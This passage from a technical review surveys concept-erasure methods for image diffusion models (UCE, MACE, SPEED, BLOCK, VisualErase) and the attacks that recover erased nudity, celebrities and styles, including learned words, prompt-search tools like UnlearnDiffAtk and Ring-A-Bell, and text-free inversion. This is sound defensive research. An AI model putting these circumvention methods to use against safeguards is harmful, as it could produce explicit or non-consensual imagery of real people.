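The method did much worse on broad categories. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and birds, one at a time. A classifier still recognised the erased class in 98.3% of images, compared with 98.6% for the unedited model.

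### Unified Concept Editing

ESD and concept ablation both need a training run. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training run with a formula that takes less than a minute to apply. The method, UCE, changes only the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. It uses the same formula to erase artists' styles, reduce nudity and correct gender stereotypes in pictures of different professions.

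Let W₀ be one of the old matrices and W its replacement. Each unwanted concept has a text vector c, and its new output should be v, the old output for the anchor. For an artist, the anchor might be "art". For nudity, UCE uses an empty prompt. The developer also lists concepts to protect, with text vectors p. With a term to limit the overall change, UCE looks for the W that minimises

Σ ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W₀p‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

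The first sum covers the concepts to erase, and the second covers the protected ones. The number λ sets how strongly to penalise changes to the matrix as a whole. This is a least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ vcᵀ + Σ W₀ppᵀ + λW₀) (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹

An example with two numbers per vector shows what this does. Let the old matrix be the identity I, which returns every input unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0), its new output should be (0, 1), λ is 0.1, and there are no protected concepts. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix, the formula gives

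W = [0.1, 0; 1, 0.1] × [1.1, 0; 0, 0.1]⁻¹ = [0.09, 0; 0.91, 1]

| Input | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the erased concept | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| (0, 1), the anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a nearby concept | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.07, 1.33) |
| (11, −10) | (11, −10) | (1, 0) |

The erased concept now gives almost the same output as the anchor. But the output for the nearby concept has also changed drastically, though the edit didn't target it. The two concepts share most of their direction, so the matrix can't redirect one without changing the other.

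The developer can add (0.8, 0.6) to the protected list. The output for that input then becomes (0.66, 0.74), which is much closer to the original. The erased concept now gives (0.19, 0.81), so the erasure is a little weaker. The anchor, which the first edit left unchanged, now gives (0.84, 0.16), because with only two dimensions, protecting one input distorts another. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have 768 dimensions, so an edit can protect far more inputs without distorting others, but this also becomes impossible as the lists grow.

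The last row of the table shows why UCE suppresses a concept without removing it. The edited model still produces the old output (1, 0) when given the input (11, −10). An ordinary prompt is unlikely to produce such an extreme input, but someone with the weights can choose the text vectors freely. Since v is W₀ applied to the anchor's text vector, UCE in effect multiplies each layer's old matrix by the same correction matrix, which depends only on the text vectors. If that correction has an inverse, as it does here, one input undoes the edit in every layer. This helps explain why Lu, Kriplani and colleagues could bring back most of what UCE had erased by searching for a new "word".

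With ordinary prompts, UCE erased objects well. In the ten-class test, a classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of images, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u, and recognition of the other classes didn't fall. UCE was weaker on nudity. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues reported a 49% reduction on the I2P prompts, compared with 64% for ESD-u, and attributed the weaker result to UCE changing only cross-attention, as ESD-x does.

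### Erasing many concepts at once

A developer who lets artists opt out may have to erase hundreds of styles, since Stable Diffusion could imitate more than 1,800 artists. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE by erasing up to 1,000 artists from a set of 1,000 and protecting the rest. Erasing 100 artists barely changed FID on ordinary captions (15.09, compared with 14.49 for the original model), but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40, and the images no longer matched their prompts well.

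Even the figure for 100 artists depended on a long list of protected artists. When Lu, Wang and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE and protected only 100 others, FID rose to 77.72, most likely because the protected list was shorter. UCE's developers had found that they needed to protect at least 500 artists to avoid side effects when erasing just ten.

Lu, Wang and colleagues designed MACE, short for mass concept erasure, for these longer lists. Editing only a concept's name can fail because the text encoder spreads information about each word across the whole prompt. When the team replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker at the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore begins with a least-squares edit that gives the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the prompt named something else, such as "sky" instead of "airplane".

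MACE then trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears in each one. Fifty training updates reduce the attention between those regions and the concept's name. The updates focus on the later steps of generation, because the early steps set only a rough outline that many people share. Changing the early steps to erase Bill Clinton could also damage pictures of Bill Murray.

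Finally, another least-squares formula merges all the LoRAs into the model. When Lu, Wang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and merged the LoRAs with a weighted average, a face detector recognised the celebrities they wanted to keep in 32% of images. The least-squares merge raised this to 62%, and concentrating on the later steps raised it to 85%.

In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same kind of task. Each percentage below is the share of images in which a detector recognised the right celebrity.

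| Method | Kept celebrities, 10 erased | Kept celebrities, 50 erased | Kept celebrities, 100 erased | Erased celebrities, 100 erased | Time to erase 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.2% | – |
| Concept ablation | 77.9% | 75.4% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 2.5 hours |
| UCE | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 4.8% | 29 minutes |
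| SPEED | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 5.9% | 5 seconds |

UCE's 0.0% is unimpressive because by then the model was also failing at ordinary captions, where its CLIPScore had fallen from 26.5 to 13.5. Bui and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they used UCE to erase 25 objects at once.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to UCE's formula, which adds together the errors on erased and protected concepts. UCE therefore trades some damage to the protected concepts for better erasure, and the damage builds up with every concept erased. SPEED allows only changes that leave the protected outputs unchanged. If Δ is the change to W, then Δp must be zero for every protected p. Fewer such changes exist as the protected list grows, so SPEED protects only the concepts that the erasure would affect most.

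These are real improvements, but 100 names is still a short list. MACE's results got worse as erasures rose from 10 to 100, and Lu, Wang and colleagues expected this to be a problem when erasing thousands. Erasing names also does little to protect private people, who are often the victims of NCII. The model usually can't generate their likeness from a name anyway, and an abuser can supply photographs instead.

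### How much nudity the edits removed

By early 2024 the published results made editing look clearly better than retraining on filtered data. Lu, Wang and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its edited versions, and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet:

| Model | All body parts counted | Female breasts, genitals and buttocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 320 |
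| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 586 | 205 |
| Concept ablation | 838 | 372 |
| ESD-x | 315 | 126 |
| UCE | 182 | 51 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 |
| MACE | 111 | 27 |

MACE did best, slightly ahead of ESD-u. Concept ablation made the model produce more nudity. Its developers had designed it to remove characters, styles and copied images, and hadn't tested it on nudity.

UCE removed 76% of the detections in Lu, Wang and colleagues' test, but only 49% in its developers' own test. One likely reason is that Lu, Wang and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", while UCE's developers erased only "nudity". If so, the result reflects the list of words as much as the method. Neither test involved anyone trying to get around the edit, a weakness that researchers later tried to fix by training the erasure against attacks.

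### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX

SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023, still uses a U-Net with cross-attention, so the early methods need little adaptation. Li and colleagues used SPEED on SDXL to turn Wonder Woman into an ordinary woman. They show only sample images for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, and all their measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are harder to edit because they have no separate cross-attention layers and use a second text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only CLIP and leaves the image-generating network unchanged. Using the edited encoder in FLUX cut nudity in the generated images by nearly half. But anyone running the model can undo the edit by restoring the original encoder, as they can with Fuchi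 and Takagi's edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

ESD's training target carries over to FLUX more easily. FLUX predicts a velocity instead of noise, but the formula keeps the same form when velocities replace the noise terms. EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for newer models like FLUX, trains a LoRA on a version of this target. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), it also penalises attention to the unwanted words and alternates this training with steps that preserve other concepts.

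*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called BLOCK, which replaces the small layer that passes information from FLUX's text encoder to its image generator. The replacement network learns to give the same outputs as the original layer, but its middle layer is 16 times as wide as its input so that it can split the text into many separate features. BLOCK then finds the features that respond to the unwanted words and makes them produce the output for an empty prompt.

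The table combines their nudity counts on the I2P prompts with one from *EraseAnything++* (2026), an improved version of EraseAnything. Both papers give the same figures for the unedited model.

| FLUX.1 [dev] | Exposed body parts | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 605 | 21.32 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 |
| BLOCK | 153 | 22.78 |

Erasure reduces nudity on FLUX by up to 75% with ordinary prompts. UCE does about as well as the methods made for newer models, but it degrades image quality more. Kumar and colleagues also found that UCE's damage accumulates when a developer erases concepts one after another, as a company might when it keeps discovering new problems. BLOCK got only slightly worse over ten erasures.

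The BLOCK paper describes its edit as impossible to remove, even for someone with the weights, a claim similar to the one made for ESD in 2023. This is wrong for FLUX.1 [dev], because the original layer is public and anyone can copy it back. It could be true of a model whose developer never released the original layer, but that would depend on how well the edit survives fine-tuning.

In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 either failed to erase harmful content reliably or erased too much. Their method pulls the model towards an anchor, as concept ablation does, and also pushes it away from the unwanted concept, as ESD does. In the comparison with the largest gap, it kept 74.7% of other celebrities recognisable, compared with 16.7% for EraseFlow, the best earlier method.

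Kumar's and Grebe's teams both point out that most of the evidence on erasure still comes from older models with U-Nets. Much of it comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and results from that model can be a poor guide to newer ones. UCE was good at erasing artists' styles from Stable Diffusion. When Kumar and colleagues used it to erase ten styles from FLUX, a classifier failed to detect the erased style in 67.4% of images, which they report as UCE's success rate. But the same classifier failed to detect the requested style in 68.2% of images from the unedited model, so by this measure UCE did not erase the styles.

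## 2023 to 2026: erased concepts recovered without changing the weights

Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested all seven erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion and recovered erased concepts from each one without changing any weights. Their paper, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, refuted the claim, made about five months earlier, that nobody could get around an edit even with the model's weights.

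Five of the seven methods were ESD, UCE, concept ablation, safe latent diffusion and ordinary negative prompts. The sixth, Forget-Me-Not, fine-tunes the cross-attention layers so that the concept's name has less influence on the image. The seventh, Selective Amnesia, fine-tunes the model to draw a substitute, such as clothed people in place of nudes, and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for other images.

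### A new word for an erased concept

Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's files, some example pictures and a powerful graphics card, and who knows which erasure method the developer used. The attacker could do anything except change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough pictures would easily bring a concept back and would not show what the edit had left in the model.

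Their tool was textual inversion, which learns the vector for an artificial "word" from the example pictures. The researchers used 6 pictures for a style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object. For objects, they erased ten classes one at a time, and a classifier checked how often the erased object appeared:

| Safeguard | Prompt names the object | Learned "word" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | – |
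| Concept ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe latent diffusion, medium | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |

Erased likenesses and artistic styles were also recovered. A face detector recognised two erased actors, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, in 8% of images when the prompt named them and in 67% when it used a learned word instead. Fifty people rated how closely images matched an erased artist's style, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7 out of 5.

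For nudity, NudeNet's average count rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the unedited model. The researchers put the learned word for nudity in front of every I2P prompt, including many that don't ask for nudity by themselves, so the higher count doesn't mean that erasure made the model worse. A fair comparison would add such a word to the unedited model's prompts too.

Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", which overstates their results. With Forget-Me-Not, the classifier found no churches or English springers in the images generated from learned words. With Selective Amnesia, it found chain saws in only 2% of the images. The test can't show whether the edit had removed the model's ability to draw these objects or the search for a word had failed.

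They did check whether textual inversion can teach a model a concept it never knew, since recovering a concept would then not show that the model had kept it. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all the digits and one with a digit left out. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit, and it also worked worse for concepts that Stable Diffusion had probably never seen. The edited models therefore probably still contained most of what textual inversion recovered from them.

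Words learned on an edited model also produced the concept in the original Stable Diffusion, which is further evidence that the edit had not blocked every input that produced the concept before. Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure works like an input filter and blocks only the inputs its developers thought of, much as the UCE matrix in the earlier example redirected (1, 0) but not (11, −10). All seven methods made the concept appear less often when a prompt named it, but the researchers said that erasing concepts after training gives "a false sense of security" and asked developers to test their edits with similar searches.

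Safe latent diffusion was the hardest safeguard to circumvent. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both it and negative prompts, so the researchers had to adapt the method to each. However, anyone with the weights can avoid both safeguards by using an ordinary sampler.

### Searching for prompts

A user can't type a learned vector. In autumn 2023, three other teams built tools that search for text a user could type, and these tools need very different levels of access.

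*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the most demanding attack, which needs the internals of both the safeguarded model and an ordinary model without the safeguard. The team took I2P prompts that a safeguard had handled correctly and turned about half of them into prompts that got past it.

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which measures how often a small change to a blocked prompt brings the erased concept back. It needs the edited model's weights but no second model or image classifier, so it takes less compute to run.

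Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the edited model. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues report its success rates at two settings in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023). The rates were 15% and 36% on ESD, 66% and 68% on Forget-Me-Not, and 85% and 89% on concept ablation. Those for concept ablation were about the same as on the unedited model.

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested all three tools on eight edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using NudeNet to detect nudity. On average, Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 25.7% of attempts, Prompting4Debugging in 55.4% and UnlearnDiffAtk in 57.5%. The gap was widest for MACE, where Ring-A-Bell succeeded 6.3% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights, succeeded 81.7% of the time.

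### Was the concept still there?

These searches show that some input brings the concept back. They give less evidence about how the edit works or what remains when a search fails. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues studied both questions in 2025.

A model can fail to draw a church for two reasons. In what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer steers the sampler towards churches, even though the network still treats pictures of churches as likely. In what they call destruction-based removal, the word may still steer correctly, but the network no longer treats such pictures as likely, so the sampler produces a different image. The right input can recover a concept suppressed by avoidance, but could not recover one that had been completely destroyed.

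Lu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 images of their 13 erased concepts to see which description fits each of seven methods: UCE, RECE, both variants of ESD, gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate more of the concept, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

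Some of the probes give the edited model visual context. In one, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 sampling steps, and the edited model finishes the picture. Another probe adds extra noise after every step, so that generation varies more than usual and may produce the erased concept. The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which shows how often they recognised concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone, so higher is better there.

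| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Picture begun by the original (10 steps) | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
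| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE, RECE and both variants of ESD appear to suppress erased concepts rather than destroy them on every probe, although RECE would have seemed robust if tested only with UnlearnDiffAtk. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concepts, followed closely by task vectors. STEREO is harder to classify because it resisted the searches and the added noise, but its model completed the erased concept in about a fifth of the images when the original model ran the first ten steps.

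A sampler settles the rough layout early, so the original model's unfinished pictures already contained some of what the classifier recognised. The methods can still be compared, because every edited model got the same head start. UCE's model turned the unfinished pictures into the erased concept 62.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent's.

The added-noise figures also overstate the probe's success because the researchers ran it several times for each case and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept. But two standard samplers that add some fresh noise at each step also brought the concept back in 13% to 21% of cases with UCE and ESD. A developer who tests an edit with only one sampler could miss this recovery.

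Lu and colleagues also masked the middle of a picture and had the edited model fill it in. The task-vector model, which had resisted learned words, filled the gap in *Starry Night* in a recognisable Van Gogh style. The scores for this probe are much less useful than the example, because the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the unmasked part, and so recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of images regardless of the method.

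For another probe, the team trained a small classifier to detect the concept in partly denoised latents. At each step, the sampler nudges the latent in the direction that raises the classifier's score. This exposed traces of the concept in models that had resisted the other probes. This probe is also the most likely to give a false alarm, because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like and may add parts of it to the image. Running the probe on a model that never learned the concept would show how large this effect is.

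In the last probe, Lu and colleagues saved each model at increasing strengths of erasure and prompted each version with the concept's name. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept and tended to settle on one replacement. With ESD, they changed abruptly into a varied mix, like the pictures the model draws without a prompt. This fits the two descriptions. If the prompt still steers the model but the concept has become unlikely, the model should settle on the same nearby alternative each time, whereas a model that the prompt no longer steers could draw almost anything. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern is only a hint, because a method that suppresses a concept can also produce a consistent replacement, as concept ablation is designed to do.

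The three methods that resisted learned words were also the worst at drawing unrelated concepts. Classifiers recognised those concepts in 52% to 60% of their images, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four methods. The weights that draw a church also help to draw other buildings, so a method that makes the model unlikely to draw churches will probably also make it worse at drawing other buildings. All seven methods fit this trade-off, but seven are too few to prove that it is unavoidable.

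### Recovery without any text

Most attacks on erased models, and most defences, work through the text input. *TINA*, by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026), presented a test that uses no text. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. The researchers take a picture of the erased concept and work backwards to a starting noise that should lead to it. They then run the edited model forwards from that noise with an empty prompt. If the concept appears, they conclude that the model still encodes its appearance.

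Five months later, in *TINA+*, Xiang and colleagues reported a serious flaw in their original test. They ran it on an untrained network with random weights, and it still "recovered" Taylor Swift in 88% of attempts and Van Gogh's style in 60%. Since the network had learned nothing, the information about the picture must have come through the starting noise. High success rates from the original TINA are therefore not evidence that an edited model retains a concept.

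TINA+ tries to exclude these false recoveries. In ordinary diffusion, the latent's overall magnitude grows predictably as noise replaces the picture. In the random network, this magnitude collapsed, so TINA+ penalises any path on which it falls far below the expected value. With the penalty and a better starting point for the search, the success rate on the random network dropped to 0% for both Taylor Swift and Van Gogh.

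Across models edited with twelve erasure methods, eight of them tested on each task, TINA+ recovered nudity in 74% to 100% of attempts (as counted by NudeNet), Van Gogh's style in 46% to 74%, and four kinds of object in 64% to 94%. The gap between TINA+ and text-based attacks was widest for STEREO. After STEREO erased three celebrities, five text-based attacks all scored 0%, while TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of attempts, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none in 50 attempts, and TINA+ recovered 42.

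Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that current methods cut the link between words and images but leave the visual knowledge in place. They may well be right, but a random network is a weak control because it can't generate images of anything, whereas an edited model still generates images well in general. Image-editing tools use similar inversions to reconstruct people's own photographs, which the model has never seen. Perhaps a competent model can also reproduce an unfamiliar painting from the right starting noise.

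TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from unedited Stable Diffusion in 76% of attempts, and from seven of the eight edited models in 60% to 74%. Either those seven edits left the style almost untouched, or the test partly measures how well a model can redraw any picture it is given. Trying TINA+ on something Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have learned, such as the Pokémon Sprigatito, would help distinguish these explanations. Pham and colleagues ran this kind of control for learned words, so their evidence that concepts remained is stronger. It would also be useful to try TINA+ on gradient ascent, which came closest to destroying concepts in Lu and colleagues' tests but wasn't among the twelve methods tested with TINA+.

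### VisualErase

In October 2026 the same team proposed an erasure method designed to withstand text-free recovery (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *VisualErase*). They take pictures that show the unwanted concept and make an edited copy of each, with the same layout but without the concept. A painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic view of the same scene, Taylor Swift gets a different face, and a naked person gets clothes.

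The model then trains on noisy versions of the originals. Instead of the true noise, it learns to predict a target chosen so that subtracting it leaves the counterpart:

target = (noisy original − a × counterpart) / b

The factors a and b scale the picture and the noise in the mixture. Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.6, and one number in the latent is 1.0 in the original picture and 0.5 in the counterpart. If the noise is 0.2, the noisy number is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.92. The target is (0.92 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6, or about 0.87, instead of the true noise, 0.2. If the model predicts 0.87, the sampler estimates the clean picture as (0.92 − 0.6 × 0.87) / 0.8, or about 0.5, which is the counterpart's value.

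The model learns this target with both the picture's prompt and an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters more. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of attempts after training with the picture's prompt alone, 2% with the empty prompt alone, and 0% with both. Training on both also damaged other images, raising FID from 14.0 to 22.0. The full method adds a third term to keep the model's predictions for the counterparts close to those of the original model. This brought FID back down to 14.7, and TINA+ still recovered nothing.

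Xiang and colleagues tested the result with seven attacks, including learned words, the three prompt-search tools and TINA+. The highest success rate of any attack was 0% for Van Gogh, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity.

The figure for nudity depends on the test used to detect it. NudeNet alone had flagged blurred shapes, male torsos, suits of armour and puppets, so the team adopted a stricter test. It combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a safety model that can answer questions about images, and counts only recognisable explicit anatomy. On 83 labelled images, the test gave no false positives and missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. The team chose the test's thresholds using those same images, so it may do worse on new ones.

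Each cell below gives the success rate according to NudeNet, followed by the rate according to the stricter judge:

| Model | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned word | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.8% / 70.5% | 100% / 39.8% | 32.4% / 3.5% | 100% / 42.4% |
| ESD | 50.5% / 20.0% | 76.1% / 5.6% | 74.7% / 46.5% | 86.4% / 39.0% |
| UCE | 29.5% / 8.4% | 78.9% / 7.7% | 49.3% / 14.8% | 97.5% / 41.5% |
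| MACE | 6.3% / 0.0% | 81.7% / 7.7% | 50.0% / 17.6% | 93.2% / 43.2% |
| RECE | 10.5% / 0.0% | 63.4% / 2.1% | 66.9% / 21.8% | 93.2% / 41.5% |
| STEREO | 8.4% / 1.1% | 25.4% / 0.0% | 16.9% / 0.7% | 97.5% / 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 4.2% / 0.0% | 30.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 19.5% / 0.0% |

VisualErase does slightly worse than STEREO against UnlearnDiffAtk by NudeNet's count, and both score zero by the stricter count. VisualErase's clear advantage is against TINA+, and it appears in both counts.

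The table also casts doubt on several years of results for other methods. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD falls from 76.1% to 5.6% under the stricter judge. Part of the drop comes from the stricter standard, since even the unedited model reaches only 39.8% on this attack. But ESD's rate is still only about a seventh of that, so many of the attacks counted as successful in earlier papers may have produced pictures that few people would call explicit. The success rate of attacks that use learned words falls much less, at least against ESD.

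VisualErase improves resistance to the attacks it was tested against, but it is less clear whether it removes a concept. Its training covers the empty-prompt case that TINA+ exploits, so a score of 0% shows that this particular route is closed. The seven attacks tested don't include Lu and colleagues' added noise, half-finished pictures or classifier guidance, and all the measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

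### What someone can recover by typing

Ordinary users of a hosted service couldn't carry out most of these attacks, because they can't enter a learned vector in a text box, choose the exact starting noise, or supply a latent that another model has partly denoised. Pham and colleagues accept that their attack has "limited practicality" for this reason, and present it as a way to learn about erasure methods.

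When a company keeps its model's weights private, the success rates of attacks that need those weights mostly don't measure the risk from its users. In tests on three celebrities erased with ESD, Xiang and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell and two other attacks that don't need the weights succeeded in at most 12% of attempts. Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, which do need them, succeeded in 90% to 100%.

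But a user without the weights can sometimes still recover erased content through prompts alone. Even the stricter judge found explicit nudity in 20% of Ring-A-Bell's attempts against ESD, compared with 5.6% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the weights. The two tools use different sets of prompts, so these rates don't show that having the weights is a disadvantage.

The objection also fails for a service that runs a model anyone can download. UnlearnDiffAtk needs the weights only to find a prompt, so one person can run the search on a downloaded copy and post the results for everyone else to use. The service can block those prompts once it learns of them, or catch the images with an output filter, but the edit itself no longer protects it.

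Services that accept pictures are harder to assess. Many let users upload an image and have the model fill in or change part of it, which closely resembles the masking test that Lu and colleagues ran, but that test is the probe with the least informative scores. Tests of companies' own services offer better evidence than experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

People who have the weights have little need for learned words or special starting noise, because they can train the model a little further. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested six erasure methods and found that very small changes to the weights often brought the concept back. For open-weight models, the success rates of attacks that leave the weights unchanged are therefore a lower bound on what a determined person can recover.

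## 2024 to 2026: erasure trained against attacks, and what it costs

If a search can find an input that brings an erased concept back, developers can run that search themselves, erase whatever it finds, and search again. Engineers already used this approach, known as adversarial training, to make image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. For concept erasure, the aim is to solve

min over weights θ [ max over inputs p of P(the image made from p shows the concept) ]

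In the inner part, the attacker looks for the input most likely to produce, say, nudity from the current weights. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights for which even that input rarely works. Nobody can check every input, so practical methods alternate between a short search for a working attack and a short edit to the weights. They differ mainly in how they search and which weights they change.

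### One round of AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, added such a search to ESD and called the result AdvUnlearn. Generating a finished picture for every candidate input would be slow, so their search compares noise predictions instead. It looks for an input that makes the edited model predict what the original model predicts for "nudity":

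attack error = ‖ε_edited(input) − ε_original("nudity")‖²

To begin a round, the program puts a random vector in front of the prompt "nudity" and adjusts the vector in 30 small steps to reduce this error. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.35 for "nudity", and ESD trained the edited model to predict 0.05. Suppose the adjusted vector brings the edited model's prediction back up to 0.30. The program then applies ESD's update to the prompt with that vector in front. If the original model also predicts 0.35 for this longer prompt, the target is again 0.05.

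The same update also limits changes to other images. The program picks 5 prompts from a list of 243 harmless ones, all of the form "a photo of" some object, and penalises any difference between the edited model's predictions and the original's. The next round starts with a new random prefix. Each round takes 79 seconds on one graphics card, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours.

Zhang and colleagues needed several attempts to get this right. They tested each version with UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that makes small changes to blocked prompts:

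| Version | Part edited | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with the search | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| ESD with the search and harmless prompts | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and harmless prompts) | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Adding the search to ESD made the model harder to attack but much worse at generating images. Adding the harmless prompts restored most of the lost image quality but undid most of the safety gain. Only moving the edit to the text encoder improved safety substantially at a tolerable FID.

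The team also used a language model to screen the harmless prompts and discard any that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the attack succeeded 38.0% of the time instead of 21.1%.

An edited text encoder also works in other models built with the same original encoder. When Zhang and colleagues put theirs into Stable Diffusion 1.5, attack success fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. In DreamShaper, a customised version of Stable Diffusion, it fell only from 90.1% to 61.3%.

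### RECE, Receler and STEREO

RECE needs no training run. UCE rewrites the matrices that turn text into keys and values, and Gong and colleagues realised that a formula can also give the input that undoes this edit. If c is the text vector for "nudity", the new input c′ is the one that minimises

Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where the sum covers all the edited matrices. In the earlier two-number example, with λ set to zero, the answer is (11, −10), the extreme input that still produced the old output. A vector this long would dominate the next edit and damage unrelated concepts, so the second term favours shorter ones. RECE erases c′ with UCE's formula, calculates a new c′ from the result, and repeats. After three rounds the new vector no longer produced nudity, and Gong and colleagues stopped there because further rounds would only have harmed the model. The whole edit took 3.4 seconds,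 compared with 62 minutes for ESD.

RECE's calculation starts from the word "nudity", which biases it toward female nudity. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from that prompt and counted 89 exposed female body parts and one male. On the I2P prompts, RECE cut detections of female nudity from 204 to 8, but those of male nudity only from 56 to 10.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, kept the original weights unchanged and inserted a small network, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together the erasers are 0.37% of the U-Net's size. Each adds a correction to its layer's output, and training pushes the model towards ESD's target. Training alternates with a search for vectors that bring the concept back when attached to its name. The search uses the same kind of attack error as AdvUnlearn.

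To limit side effects, the team used the attention weights to find which parts of the picture the concept's name influenced, and penalised corrections elsewhere. They tested this on ten everyday objects using paraphrased prompts, such as one about a stealth bomber for "airplane". Adding the search reduced how often the erased object appeared from 26.3% to 17.6%. Recognition of other objects rose slightly, from 79.8% to 82.1%.

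The erasers are convenient for a hosted service, which can combine several without retraining. With open weights, anyone can delete them.

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) observed in *STEREO* that repeated erasing ruins a model, so they used the repeatedly erased model only to collect attacks. The first stage erases the concept, uses textual inversion to learn a "word" that brings it back, erases that word too, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. They also tried erasing synonyms instead of learned words, but when the erased concept was churches, a learned word could still bring it back.

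In the second stage, they discard the damaged model and return to the original. They fine-tune it in a single run, pushing it away from the concept's name and all the collected words, and towards anchor concepts meant to preserve everything else.

### Were the test attacks new?

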